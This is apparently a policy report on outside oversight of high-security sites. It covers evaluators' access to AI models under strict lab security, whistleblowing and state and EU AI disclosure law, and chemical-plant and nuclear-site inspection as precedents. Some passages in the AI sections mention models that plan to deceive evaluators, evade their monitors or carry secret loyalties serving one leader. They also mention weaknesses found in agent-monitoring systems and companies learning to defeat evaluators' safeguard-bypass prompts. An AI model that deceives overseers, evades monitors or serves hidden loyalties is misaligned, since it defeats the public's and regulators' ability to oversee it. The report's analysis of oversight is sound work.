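An outside evaluator today usually sends prompts to a model over the internet. With an SL5 network, she would have to visit a secured room, which could be in an office far from the data center, and she would need an escort or months of vetting. These requirements would slow her down, but some of the draft's less conspicuous rules could harm her tests more.

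The draft calls for companies to screen everything a model might read, including prompts and evaluation data, and to quarantine attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. Evaluators make such attempts as part of safety testing, so the security system will block much of a test unless the company's human reviewers let their prompts through. Because the company would also keep samples of the attacks it detects, its engineers could learn to defeat those particular prompts before the next test.

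The ban on unsigned code creates a similar problem, because the company would see an evaluator's program before running it in the enclave. The company could assign the review to security staff who are not allowed to share the program with the model's developers. It could also approve a general testing program once and let the evaluator choose new questions on the day of the test.

To reduce outgoing data, the draft suggests removing a model's "thinking," the text it writes while working through a problem, before its answers leave the enclave. This would deprive evaluators of some of their best evidence about whether a model is planning to deceive them. The company could let evaluators read the text inside the enclave instead, but the text is also small enough to send out. A test that produces 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, creates roughly 45 megabytes of data, which would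 take an hour to send at 100,000 bits per second.

Keeping all copies of the weights on site limits outside oversight more. An outside laboratory couldn't retrain a copy on its own computers to find out what the model can do with its safeguards removed. It would have to do this on site, where the company could give it too little computing time.

Other controls would help an overseer. Under the draft, AI chips must be able to prove cryptographically to a remote party which firmware they are running, and the company must keep tamper-evident logs of these checks. RAND's SL4 adds detailed logs of who had access. If a lab says nobody used a model before its safety tests were finished, an investigator with these records could check the claim. At a company where weights sit on laptops, the investigator would have to take the company's word. But tamper-evident logs only make it hard to alter entries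 secretly. The investigator still needs a legal right to read them, and the company must not have deleted them.

### Testing under secrecy so far

Several arrangements already let outsiders test models under tight restrictions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

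In 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks probing some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Giving access to outside researchers who report such flaws makes the company more secure.

The US agency in charge of nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024, including in a Top Secret setting. The agency couldn't give Anthropic its classified findings, and Anthropic didn't want to give the agency its customers' conversations. Instead, the agency shared a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build a filter that it tested on invented conversations. This protected both the classified findings and the customers' conversations, but the public has to trust the agency and Anthropic about what the classified tests found.

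The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests a wider range of models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the tests will take place in classified environments. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Companies also give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards, which lets its testers see roughly what a thief could do with the model.

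CAISI's staff can act as cleared inspectors, outsiders who have passed a government security check and are allowed to see secret material. But the agreements are voluntary, so a company that dislikes the tests can withdraw.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added another secret process. The order directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and asks developers of models above a classified threshold to give the government access for up to 30 days before the models go to selected partners. It explicitly gives no authority to require licenses or permits for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* (2026). Testers therefore can't use the order to block a release, even if they find a danger.

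The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes adding federally funded research centers as assessors, since they already have secure facilities and cleared staff and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would add time and cost, but it would answer the claim that secrecy rules out a second opinion.

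*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US proposal from November 2026, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. It argues that outside researchers usually arrive only after something has gone wrong. A resident examiner would suit a high-security site because the company would have to vet and enroll the examiner only once.

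### Employees who want to report a danger

When few outsiders can enter a data center, employees become a more important source of warnings. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that they can spot AI risks far better than regulators can. It also finds that existing laws protect them poorly. Many cover only reports of lawbreaking, so they don't help an employee who reports a dangerous but legal practice. Employees may also hold much of their pay as company shares, which the laws don't explicitly protect.

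Strict security makes it harder for employees to report concerns. Employees who work on separate projects see less of what their colleagues do. The SL5 draft bans cameras and other recording devices from secure rooms and requires confidentiality agreements, which for people in the top tier include restrictions after they leave. Activity logs might show that an employee opened a file the day before a regulator received a complaint. The logs could also support the employee's account if the company denied it.

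A company can keep these controls and still give employees a safe way to report. Its confidentiality agreement could name the officials they may contact, and a cleared inspector could read the documents on site so that employees wouldn't have to smuggle them out. A lawful route through an official is even more important if the work is classified, because an employee who goes to a reporter may be committing a crime.

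California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects some of these employees. Those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents may report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk to the state attorney general or federal authorities, even if the company has broken no law. An engineer with other duties who sees such a danger may have to rely on weaker general protections.

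### What developers may redact in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

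A developer may black out parts of the published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years.

Under these conditions, a reader can see that information is missing and ask whether the stated reason makes sense, and an investigator can later seek the original. A company would have good grounds to hide the data limit on its weight enclaves, but poor grounds to hide that a model had evaded its monitors in a test. It might still use the mosaic argument to hide the test result, and the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the redaction beforehand.

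The law's incident rules have a larger gap, because a developer must report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency stole a model and used it quietly, the developer might never have to report the theft. The incident reports California receives are also exempt from its public-records law.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought its wording close to that of California's law, including on redactions. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. New York is also creating an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers.

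Under the version that New York legislators passed in June 2025, the public would have seen a redacted safety plan, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security agency could have asked for one with only the redactions that federal law required. This is better than simply keeping the original on file, because an official could check the redactions without first opening an investigation. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in 2025, when it let METR read a report on sabotage risks without the redactions in the public version.

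Both state laws may be short-lived. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### The European Union's powers and exclusions

The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger rights to information. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and can have the model withdrawn from the market. If the documents aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access through the model's usual online interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

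The EU AI Act protects trade secrets mainly by restricting the officials who request information. They must keep the secrets confidential, secure the data they receive and ask only for what they need. The act also requires developers of the riskiest models to protect the models and the buildings that house them. These developers must therefore maintain strong security and allow outside access, and can't use either duty as an excuse for neglecting the other.

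A developer could still object that European officials can't enter an American facility whose staff need US government vetting. The SL5 draft leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens. This should rarely matter for a model on sale in Europe, since the Commission can use it over the internet, as customers already do. It would matter more if officials wanted to examine the model's internal workings.

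The act's focus on the European market is a more important limit. The Commission may have no authority over a model that an American company uses only for its own research, which is the main use case in the SL5 draft. In the United States, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. California's summaries of internal risks are a modest start.

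The act also excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them. The word "exclusively" keeps this exclusion fairly narrow. A system's civilian uses remain covered even if its developer moves the servers into a guarded room or wins a defense contract. But if the developer builds a separate system only for an intelligence agency, the Commission has no authority over it, and any oversight has to come from national governments.

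### Secrecy and the concentration of power

Strict security can limit knowledge of a company's best model to a few people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power. They also described models with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve everyone but actually serve one leader. The fewer people who can examine a model, the less likely anyone is to notice such a loyalty and object. If AI systems also do most of the research, the company will have fewer employees who could refuse to help seize power.

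Regulators can't oversee a model once a foreign state has stolen its weights. A regulator can question a company about its model, read the logs and ask a court to stop it, but can't do any of this to a foreign intelligence agency running a copy on its own computers. Deleting the original wouldn't delete the copy either. Anyone who wants AI companies to answer to the public therefore has a strong reason to want the weights well protected.

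Good security also makes some abuses of power harder. Planting a secret loyalty in a model is much harder for an engineer if two people must approve each change and the chips reject unsigned code. These safeguards are weaker against an executive who can choose both approvers and controls the signing keys. In that case, the executive's authority over the staff is a greater danger than the facility's isolation from outsiders.

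*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for Washington to treat lab security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The government has expertise that companies lack. But giving the president's agencies control over who enters the facilities would concentrate power in the executive branch instead of the company. An examiner who answers to Congress or a court would reduce that risk, which stronger security alone can't do.

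Admitting outsiders increases the risk of theft. If 30 people can access the weights and the company gives access to five outside evaluators, a foreign spy has 35 people to bribe or blackmail instead of 30. The copy-resistant interfaces that RAND recommends would reduce this risk.

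## Disclosure of chemical plant hazards in the United States

Anyone in the United States may read an official estimate of how far a chemical plant's worst accident could spread, but usually only on paper, in a government reading room, and without copying it. Congress and two federal agencies worked out this compromise in 1999 and 2000 because neighbors need to know about the danger, but terrorists might use the same information to choose a target. It is an example of tiered disclosure, in which the amount of information people get depends on how much they need it.

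### Inventories and worst-case estimates

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 residents. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, as the Center for Effective Government's *Yet Another Chemical Plant Fire in Texas Underscores the Importance of Disclosure* recounts. Companies that store large amounts of hazardous chemicals must file a yearly inventory, usually called a Tier II report, with the state, the fire department and a local emergency planning committee. The threshold is generally 10,000 pounds, but it is 500 pounds for ammonia. The committee writes an emergency plan and gives residents information about the chemicals.

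An inventory shows what a plant stores, but not what an accident could do to the neighbors. Congress filled this gap in 1990, when it amended the Clean Air Act. Under a 1996 EPA rule, plants with more than a set amount of certain toxic or flammable substances must submit a risk management plan, which covers past accidents, prevention and emergency response. The plan must also estimate how far a toxic cloud, fire or blast could travel in the worst case before it stopped threatening serious short-term harm. If that distance is $r$, the people at risk are those inside a circle around the plant with an area of

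$$A=\pi r^2$$

According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), 90% of worst-case toxic releases could harm people no more than six miles away. A six-mile circle covers about 113 square miles. It includes everyone who could be harmed, but the wind would carry a real cloud over only part of it. About 177 million Americans live in at least one of these circles, according to a letter to EPA from the environmental health network Coming Clean (2025).

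### The 1999 compromise

EPA had planned to put the complete plans online. Security officials objected, and in 1999 Congress restricted the worst-case estimates and ordered studies of the risks and benefits of publishing them. The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that terrorists might well try to cause a chemical release, and that an online database would give them "one-stop shopping" by letting them compare 15,000 plants and pick the best target. The department also thought that fewer people would seek the data for criminal purposes if they couldn't get it anonymously. EPA's study found that disclosure would probably make accidents rarer and less severe.

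The rules of August 2000, set out in eCFR's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), tried to respect both findings:

| Who | What they can see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, online or by phone or mail | Whether an address might be inside a plant's circle | None |
| Anyone, in a reading room | Worst-case estimates for up to 10 plants a month, anywhere in the country | Photo ID and a signature; no copies |
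| People who live or work nearby | Estimates for every plant that could affect their local committee's area | Proof of address or workplace, and a signature; no copies |
| Federal, state and local officials, including firefighters | Electronic data for official use | Criminal penalties for unlawful release |
| Approved researchers | Estimates with the plants' names | Criminal penalties for unlawful release |

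The monthly limit makes it hard to compile a national list of targets. One person would need 100 years to read about the roughly 12,000 plants now in the program. The limit does little to stop an attacker who already has a particular plant in mind, although he would have to show identification. But the Department of Justice was mainly worried about attackers choosing among plants, and the limit makes that harder. In principle, it also has little effect on neighbors, because it doesn't apply to plants that could harm them.

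Reading rooms are much less convenient in practice. The government set up 55 of them, according to an EPA notice on FR Tracker, but 13 states, including Oregon and Virginia, have none on the list in EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*. At some, visitors must make an appointment and name the plants several days ahead so that staff can have the pages printed elsewhere and delivered. EPA has since closed the information center that the same page lists for phone help. PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules* gives an official estimate of only 385 users and other respondents a year, including state and local agencies. The number may be low because few people are interested or because the trip puts them off.

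Local officials can save residents the trip by letting anyone read the estimates without showing identification. They may also tell people the results, as long as they don't reproduce that part of the plan. Residents can get this help only where the local committee is active. In a 2023 survey, states classed 2,554 committees as active and 1,236, about a third, as inactive or unknown.

### Secret security plans and inspections

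After the attacks of September 11, 2001, EPA also took the rest of the plans off its website, although Congress had restricted only the worst-case estimates. People could still request the unrestricted parts under the Freedom of Information Act.

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security started the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS. By 2023 the program had classified about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, including ones for fences, access control and cybersecurity. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and the government could order a plant to correct its failings.

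The security plans and vulnerability assessments belonged to a new class of protected records, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. The public couldn't get them through records requests, and even officials needed training and a reason to see them. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act offers similar secrecy for information that companies submit voluntarily, but under CFATS the documents were compulsory and inspectors checked them against the site. The inspectors found problems such as unmonitored intrusion alarms and missing background checks. Publishing these findings before the problems were fixed would have helped intruders more than nearby residents. The secrecy was reasonable as long as the inspections continued.

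The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program lapsed in July 2023. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports that the House had voted 409-1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the program, can no longer make plants assess their own security or fix weaknesses, and it can't collect the information it would need to identify the most dangerous plants. The Government Accountability Office found that the number of CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

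The end of CFATS also weakened the plants' defenses. The program had been checking about 500,000 workers and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, at a cost of about $500,000 a year. Companies can't search the list themselves, and the companies GAO interviewed called losing this service their greatest security problem. In September 2026 GAO recommended a voluntary version, but the department disagreed. CFATS provided both security and outside oversight, so the two were not in competition here.

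### The explosion at West, Texas

Even while CFATS was running, it depended on companies to report their chemicals. The West Fertilizer Company, in a Texas town of about 2,800 people, had never filed an initial report with the program, so no CFATS inspector had visited the plant.

On April 17, 2013, the West Fertilizer Company plant caught fire. About 20 minutes after the fire was first reported, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate detonated. This common fertilizer can explode when heated or contaminated. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people, according to the federal Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). The blast damaged more than 150 buildings, including a nursing home 500 feet away and a school 552 feet away.

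The safety board's findings show what each group knew beforehand:

- EPA had a risk management plan for the plant's 17 tons of ammonia. Ammonium nitrate wasn't on the agency's list of regulated substances, so the plan didn't have to cover it.
- The company reported its ammonia to the state, the county committee and the fire department every year from 2000 on, but it first reported the ammonium nitrate in its inventory for 2012.
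- The county committee left the plant out of its emergency plan altogether. It had misread an exemption for fertilizer that retailers sell to farmers, which doesn't apply to emergency planning or to chemicals a company blends itself.
- The volunteer fire department had never planned or trained for a fire at the plant, and probably didn't know that the fertilizer could detonate.
- Some employees didn't know either. They did know the security rules for selling it, such as checking that buyers were registered.

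Secrecy explains very little of this. Texas had for decades given the inventories to anyone who asked, according to the Texas Tribune, but they didn't list the ammonium nitrate until the 2012 report. Residents could also visit the reading room in Dallas, 80 miles away, but it had only an estimate for an ammonia leak and nothing about a fertilizer explosion. The main failures were a gap in EPA's list, missing reports and a lack of training. Only one apparent failure resembles secrecy. The board found no evidence that the company had shared its risk management plan with the county committee or the firefighters, who were both entitled to see it.

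Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion* quotes the board as saying that employees and responders were more aware of the hazards of the plant's ammonia than of those of its ammonium nitrate. EPA's rule may be why, since it required a hazard review and an emergency program for the ammonia. But this is a single plant, and people in farming towns may know about ammonia anyway.

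Texas responded by releasing less information. On May 22, 2014, Greg Abbott, then the state attorney general, ruled that the public had no right to the inventories because they could help someone build a bomb, according to the Texas Observer's *Greg Abbott's Hazmat Hide-and-Seek* (2014). He relied on the same Homeland Security Act that the state's utility commission now cites to withhold data center locations. A separate section of the act on weapons, quoted by the Texas Attorney General, covers information "more than likely to assist" in making an explosive. The act fits the inventories better than it fits data center locations, because ammonium nitrate is a bomb ingredient.

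A few days later, a building that held ammonium nitrate burned down in Athens, Texas. Shipp (2014), reporting for the television station WFAA, asked the state for the plant's inventory, and the state refused. Abbott suggested that people drive around and ask companies what they stored. When reporters tried this, scores of facilities wouldn't tell them, according to *Texas Policy Makers Address Ammonium Nitrate Storage*, by the advocacy group Environment America. Abbott partly backed down in July. Fertilizer dealers advertise, so a would-be bomber could have found one without an inventory, but people living near a warehouse had few other ways to learn what was inside.

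### EPA's changing rules

The explosion led President Obama to order a review of chemical safety, and EPA's disclosure rules have changed with each administration since:

- In January 2017 EPA gave any member of the public the right to ask a plant for information about its chemical hazards and get an answer within 45 days. Plants also had to hold a public meeting within 90 days of a serious accident.
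- In December 2019 EPA kept the meetings but repealed the right to ask. It said the earlier rule had given too little weight to security, because gathering public facts in one place could reveal a plant's weaknesses. This was a version of the mosaic argument.
- In March 2024 EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024) restored the right for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. EPA also opened an online data tool with a map, which covered nearly 12,000 plants but left out the restricted worst-case estimates.
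- In April 2025 EPA took the tool offline late on a Friday, as The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025) reported. The American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked for its removal on security grounds, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*.
- In February 2026 EPA proposed to repeal the right to ask again and rely on an online tool instead. The tool would list each plant's regulated chemicals, accidents and emergency contacts, but would have no map, and people could search only by county or plant name.

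The right to ask plants for hazard information has never taken effect. EPA repealed the 2017 version before plants had to comply, and plants have until May 2027 to comply with the 2024 version. EPA's web page for the program, *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*, still described the 2026 plan as a proposal in late August, and EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

The proposal has some merit. People could find every plant's information on one website, which is easier than writing to a company that may not want to reply. EPA estimates that plants would save $12.7 million a year, or about $1,000 each. But the security case for removing the map is weak. EPA says that it knows of no new data linking the release of such information to crime, and that its public Toxics Release Inventory has caused no added security risk. The Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ)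 guesses in a guide for journalists that the inventory already lists most or all of the same plants. Without the map, an attacker could still plot the addresses in an afternoon, but a resident near a county line might miss a nearby plant by never thinking to search the next county.

The data group EDGI (2026) objected that EPA's removal of information had made it harder for the public to comment on the proposal.

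### Evidence on attacks and preparedness

For evidence about attackers, EPA cites a 2021 study by Matteo Iaiani and colleagues, who searched for records of deliberate attacks on industrial plants and found 84 in the chemical and petrochemical industries. None of the terrorist attacks in North America, excluding those on pipelines and transport, happened after the 1970s. This is reassuring, but it can't show that full online publication would be safe, because the government has restricted access to the worst-case estimates since 1999. Attacks are also so rare that a modest increase in the risk would be hard to detect.

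The fire at the plant in West, Texas, may have been deliberate. Federal investigators announced in 2016 that someone had set it, but they named no suspect, and no public evidence connects the fire to anything the plant had disclosed.

Accidents are far more common than attacks. According to EPA, 757 plants had at least one reportable accident between 2014 and 2023, and 177 of them had more than one. This record is a reason to give neighbors information, but not a conclusive one, since a successful attack on the most dangerous plant could kill more people than all of those accidents combined.

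The research on benefits is weaker than EPA's use of it suggests. A 2020 review by Holly Carter and colleagues found that communities prepare better if they have information before a disaster, and a 2025 update found that any such education improved people's knowledge and intention to act. More intensive training worked better. Both reviews looked at teaching, and the public may learn little from a database that few people visit. Two other studies cited by EPA in 2017 found that information about chemical inventories helped house prices reflect risk and helped communities allocate money for emergencies.

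None of this research, as EPA describes it, tests whether plants have fewer accidents once their hazards are public. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years, but this doesn't show whether disclosure reduces accidents, because many other things affect that number.

### What the limits cost

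The reading-room rules have lasted for 26 years, and no attacker is known to have used a reading room to choose a plant. The rules show that a government can make hazard information hard to collect in bulk while still letting neighbors read about the plants near them. This is better than withholding the information from everyone, as Texas did with its inventories.

The burden falls mostly on people with little time or money. A worker paid by the hour may lose a day's wages to read a few pages that she can't copy and show to her town council. She can take notes, but the council may reasonably want to see the document. EPA could reduce this burden, because the rules already allow it to build a database that people can read but not copy. EPA doesn't list one among the ways the public can see this information. Users could photograph the screen, but the database could require them to identify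 themselves and limit how many distant plants they look up.

Emergency responders need hazard information before a fire starts. The fire at West, Texas, began in the evening, when no reading room was open, and the firefighters had about 20 minutes before the explosion. They had a legal right to the information, but it did not help them because nobody had used the information to make a plan for that building. The law should require companies to deliver hazard information to the people who face the greatest danger, and to explain it, without waiting for them to ask.

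The address checker would be the easiest tool for data center regulators to copy. A resident would enter her address and learn whether a nearby site's generators, fuel tanks or water use might affect her. But the results would depend on operators' reports, which most Texas operators haven't filed.

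## Independent inspection of US nuclear sites

For about four decades, the US government made nuclear weapons in secret and let the agency that ran the plants judge whether they were safe. Congress changed this in 1988 by creating an outside board whose staff hold security clearances. Civilian power reactors have armed guards and secret security plans, but federal inspectors work inside them every day. Outside inspection is therefore possible at some of the most heavily protected sites in the country, although disputes since 2025 show how easily an administration can weaken it.

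### Rocky Flats and the FBI raid

The Atomic Energy Commission ran the weapons plants during the early Cold War, and the Department of Energy took them over in 1977. Each agency wrote its own safety rules and checked its own compliance. The government shielded the plants from outside oversight to maximize production, and workers, neighbors and the environment suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026).

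The Rocky Flats plant, about 16 miles from Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. In 1957 a fire there burned through filters that kept plutonium out of the outside air, and officials told the public little about it. After a larger fire in 1969, outside scientists tested soil beyond the fence and found plutonium. Much of it had come from drums of contaminated oil that had leaked outdoors for years, which managers knew about and neighbors did not. The government had good reason to hide the design of the cores, because Soviet spies were a real threat, but hiding the leaks did nothing to protect that design.

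The Department of Energy also argued that the federal hazardous-waste statute didn't apply to its weapons plants, until a court in Tennessee ruled against it in 1984. Two years later, an internal department memo described some of the waste facilities at Rocky Flats as illegal.

The FBI learned about the plant from James Stone, an engineer whom the contractor Rockwell International had laid off. He gave agents thousands of pages of documents. In December 1988, an FBI aircraft took infrared images at night. Agents took these as a sign that Rockwell was secretly burning waste in an incinerator that was supposed to be shut down. On June 6, 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and EPA raided the plant. To get past its heavily armed guards, they arranged a briefing about a terrorist threat, then served the managers with a search warrant.

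Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The charges concerned illegally stored waste and polluted water, not secret incineration. Grand jurors also wanted to indict individual officials, but prosecutors refused, and a judge withheld the jury's report until 1993, when he released a redacted version. The plant had stopped making plutonium cores in late 1989 and never resumed. The cleanup lasted until 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

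Rocky Flats was still subject to the courts despite its guards and secrecy, but investigators needed an insider, an aircraft and a ruse to get in. An inspector with a regular right of entry could have checked in person whether the incinerator was running. That would also have been fairer to Rockwell if the infrared images were misleading.

### A board that can advise but not order

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988, nine months before the raid. By then, reporters had described contamination and safety violations at weapons plants across the country, according to AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. The Board took up Rocky Flats soon after it began work, and in 1990 it recommended that the department deal with plutonium that had collected in the plant's ventilation ducts.

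The Board is independent of the Department of Energy. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), in 2020 the Board oversaw more than 150 facilities at ten sites and had ten resident inspectors at five of those sites. The inspectors watch daily operations, write weekly reports and answer questions from state officials, reporters and the public.

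The 1988 law gave the Board access to whatever facilities, staff and information it "considers necessary," so the department can't decide what its overseer needs to see. But the Secretary of Energy can refuse access to anyone who lacks a security clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties. This may be a weakness, because the department also grants the clearances.

The Board can make formal recommendations, but it can't fine anyone or close a plant. The secretary must accept or reject each recommendation in writing, publish the answer with reasons, and report to Congress. If the secretary accepts a recommendation, the department must write a plan to carry it out. The Board can also impose a legally binding requirement that the department report on a safety problem by a set date.

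A secretary can still ignore a danger, although these powers make it embarrassing to do so. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation about protecting workers from radioactive tritium at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The Board responded by requiring an annual report on safety improvements there. The department missed the April 2026 deadline for that report, according to a letter the Board wrote that month (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

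### The dispute over Order 140.1

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which replaced its manual on working with the Board. Some of its complaints about the manual seem fair. In a July 2018 document that GAO cites, the department objected that the manual let the Board accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out recommendations, a power the law doesn't give it. The directors of the national laboratories had also complained that the Board had become the de facto regulator of all the department's work, including work unrelated to national security. The department wanted to clarify who was responsible for safety and to reduce costs. But it didn't ask the Board for comments until 18 days before it issued the order.

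The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2018) raised four objections in a letter to Energy Secretary Rick Perry. Congress largely sided with the Board in a defense law passed in December 2019.

| What Order 140.1 did | The Board's objection | The position after the 2019 law |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the words "as the Board considers necessary" from the rule on access | The Board decides what it needs, not the department | The department must give "prompt and unfettered access" to what the Board considers necessary |
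| Let officials withhold drafts and close internal discussions | Safety advice often has to come before a decision | The Board may see this material but may not publish it |
| Defined the public as people outside the site | Workers on the site also need protection | The Board's mission explicitly includes employees and contractors |
| Exempted facilities that the department classed as lower-hazard | The department can't decide which facilities the Board may oversee | The secretary has only narrow grounds for refusing access |

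While the order was in force, it limited Board staff's access to meetings. At the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, staff had for decades observed meetings in which experts discuss whether that work is safe. In 2018 officials excluded them from the part of those meetings where the experts deliberate. The following April, a Board member said that officials at a site she didn't name had turned staff away from certain meetings "two times in a row" (Leone, 2019, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*).

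Perry replied by letter that the order didn't hinder the Board and that the Department consistently shared information about internal deliberations once it had reached a position (Department of Energy, 2018). That would be enough for an auditor who checks finished work, but it defeats much of the purpose of having an adviser. If engineers have already chosen a design without sprinklers, adding them will cost more and the engineers will have a decision to defend.

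The department was reasonably concerned that experts might speak less freely in front of outsiders. The 2019 law dealt with this by letting the Board listen but barring it from publishing what it heard. The department issued a revised order, 140.1A, in June 2020, and the two agencies signed an agreement on access in 2022.

### The Board since 2025

The dispute returned in 2026, when the Board had only one member. Shetty (2025) reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that the Board lost its quorum of three early in 2025 and that the acting chairman's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, a radiation safety specialist. GAO (2025) had warned that a one-member Board could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. The 2019 law that strengthened the Board's right of access was partly responsible for the shortage of members. It also stopped most members from staying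 on after their terms expired, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025).

By the summer of 2026, President Trump had announced no nominees to the Board, although the White House had requested $45 million for it for 2027, up from $42 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The Board therefore has money for its staff but has lost its strongest formal power.

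On March 10, 2026, two senior department officials sent field offices a memo on the limits of the Board's authority. They told the offices not to give the Board draft standards or records of internal deliberations. Offices that thought a request might exceed the Board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters. The memo was to take priority over existing orders until the department rewrote them.

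The memo correctly states that the Board only gives advice and that its functions don't include the safety of the weapons themselves. But as the Board pointed out in April, the memo left out the sentence that follows the weapon safety exclusion and entitles the Board to any weapons information it needs for its other work. The memo also revived the argument about drafts that Congress had rejected in 2019.

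The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no access denials for the first half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, the Board (2026) listed eight explicit denials and called its access problems "the most significant in its history." It couldn't review the electrical testers that Pantex workers use on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be very dangerous.

Officials explained the eight refusals by saying that a meeting was only for the department's own people, that a document was for internal use, or that a report also covered buildings outside the Board's authority. They never cited a missing security clearance, because the Board's staff held clearances that met the usual security objection.

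Delay can limit oversight as much as refusal. The Department of Energy is building an underground laboratory in Nevada for experiments that use plutonium without setting off a nuclear chain reaction. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board spent five months asking to discuss the laboratory's fire protection. During that time, officials conditionally exempted the laboratory from some fire-safety requirements, although the department's own experts had found that an exemption wasn't technically justified, according to a January report by the Board (2026).

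In July 2026 the Board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the department to review documents for sensitive information. It had withdrawn technical documents for a similar review after the September 11 attacks. Such reviews are sensible, but the department has an interest in a slow one because the weekly reports describe its own failings.

The Board still reports safety problems, however. It warned Congress about a June 2026 fire at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reports that this was the fourth preventable fire of its kind since 2023 and that most glove boxes there lack the automatic fire suppression they are supposed to have. A September staff report described two narrowly avoided accidents at an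 underground nuclear waste site in the same state, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026).

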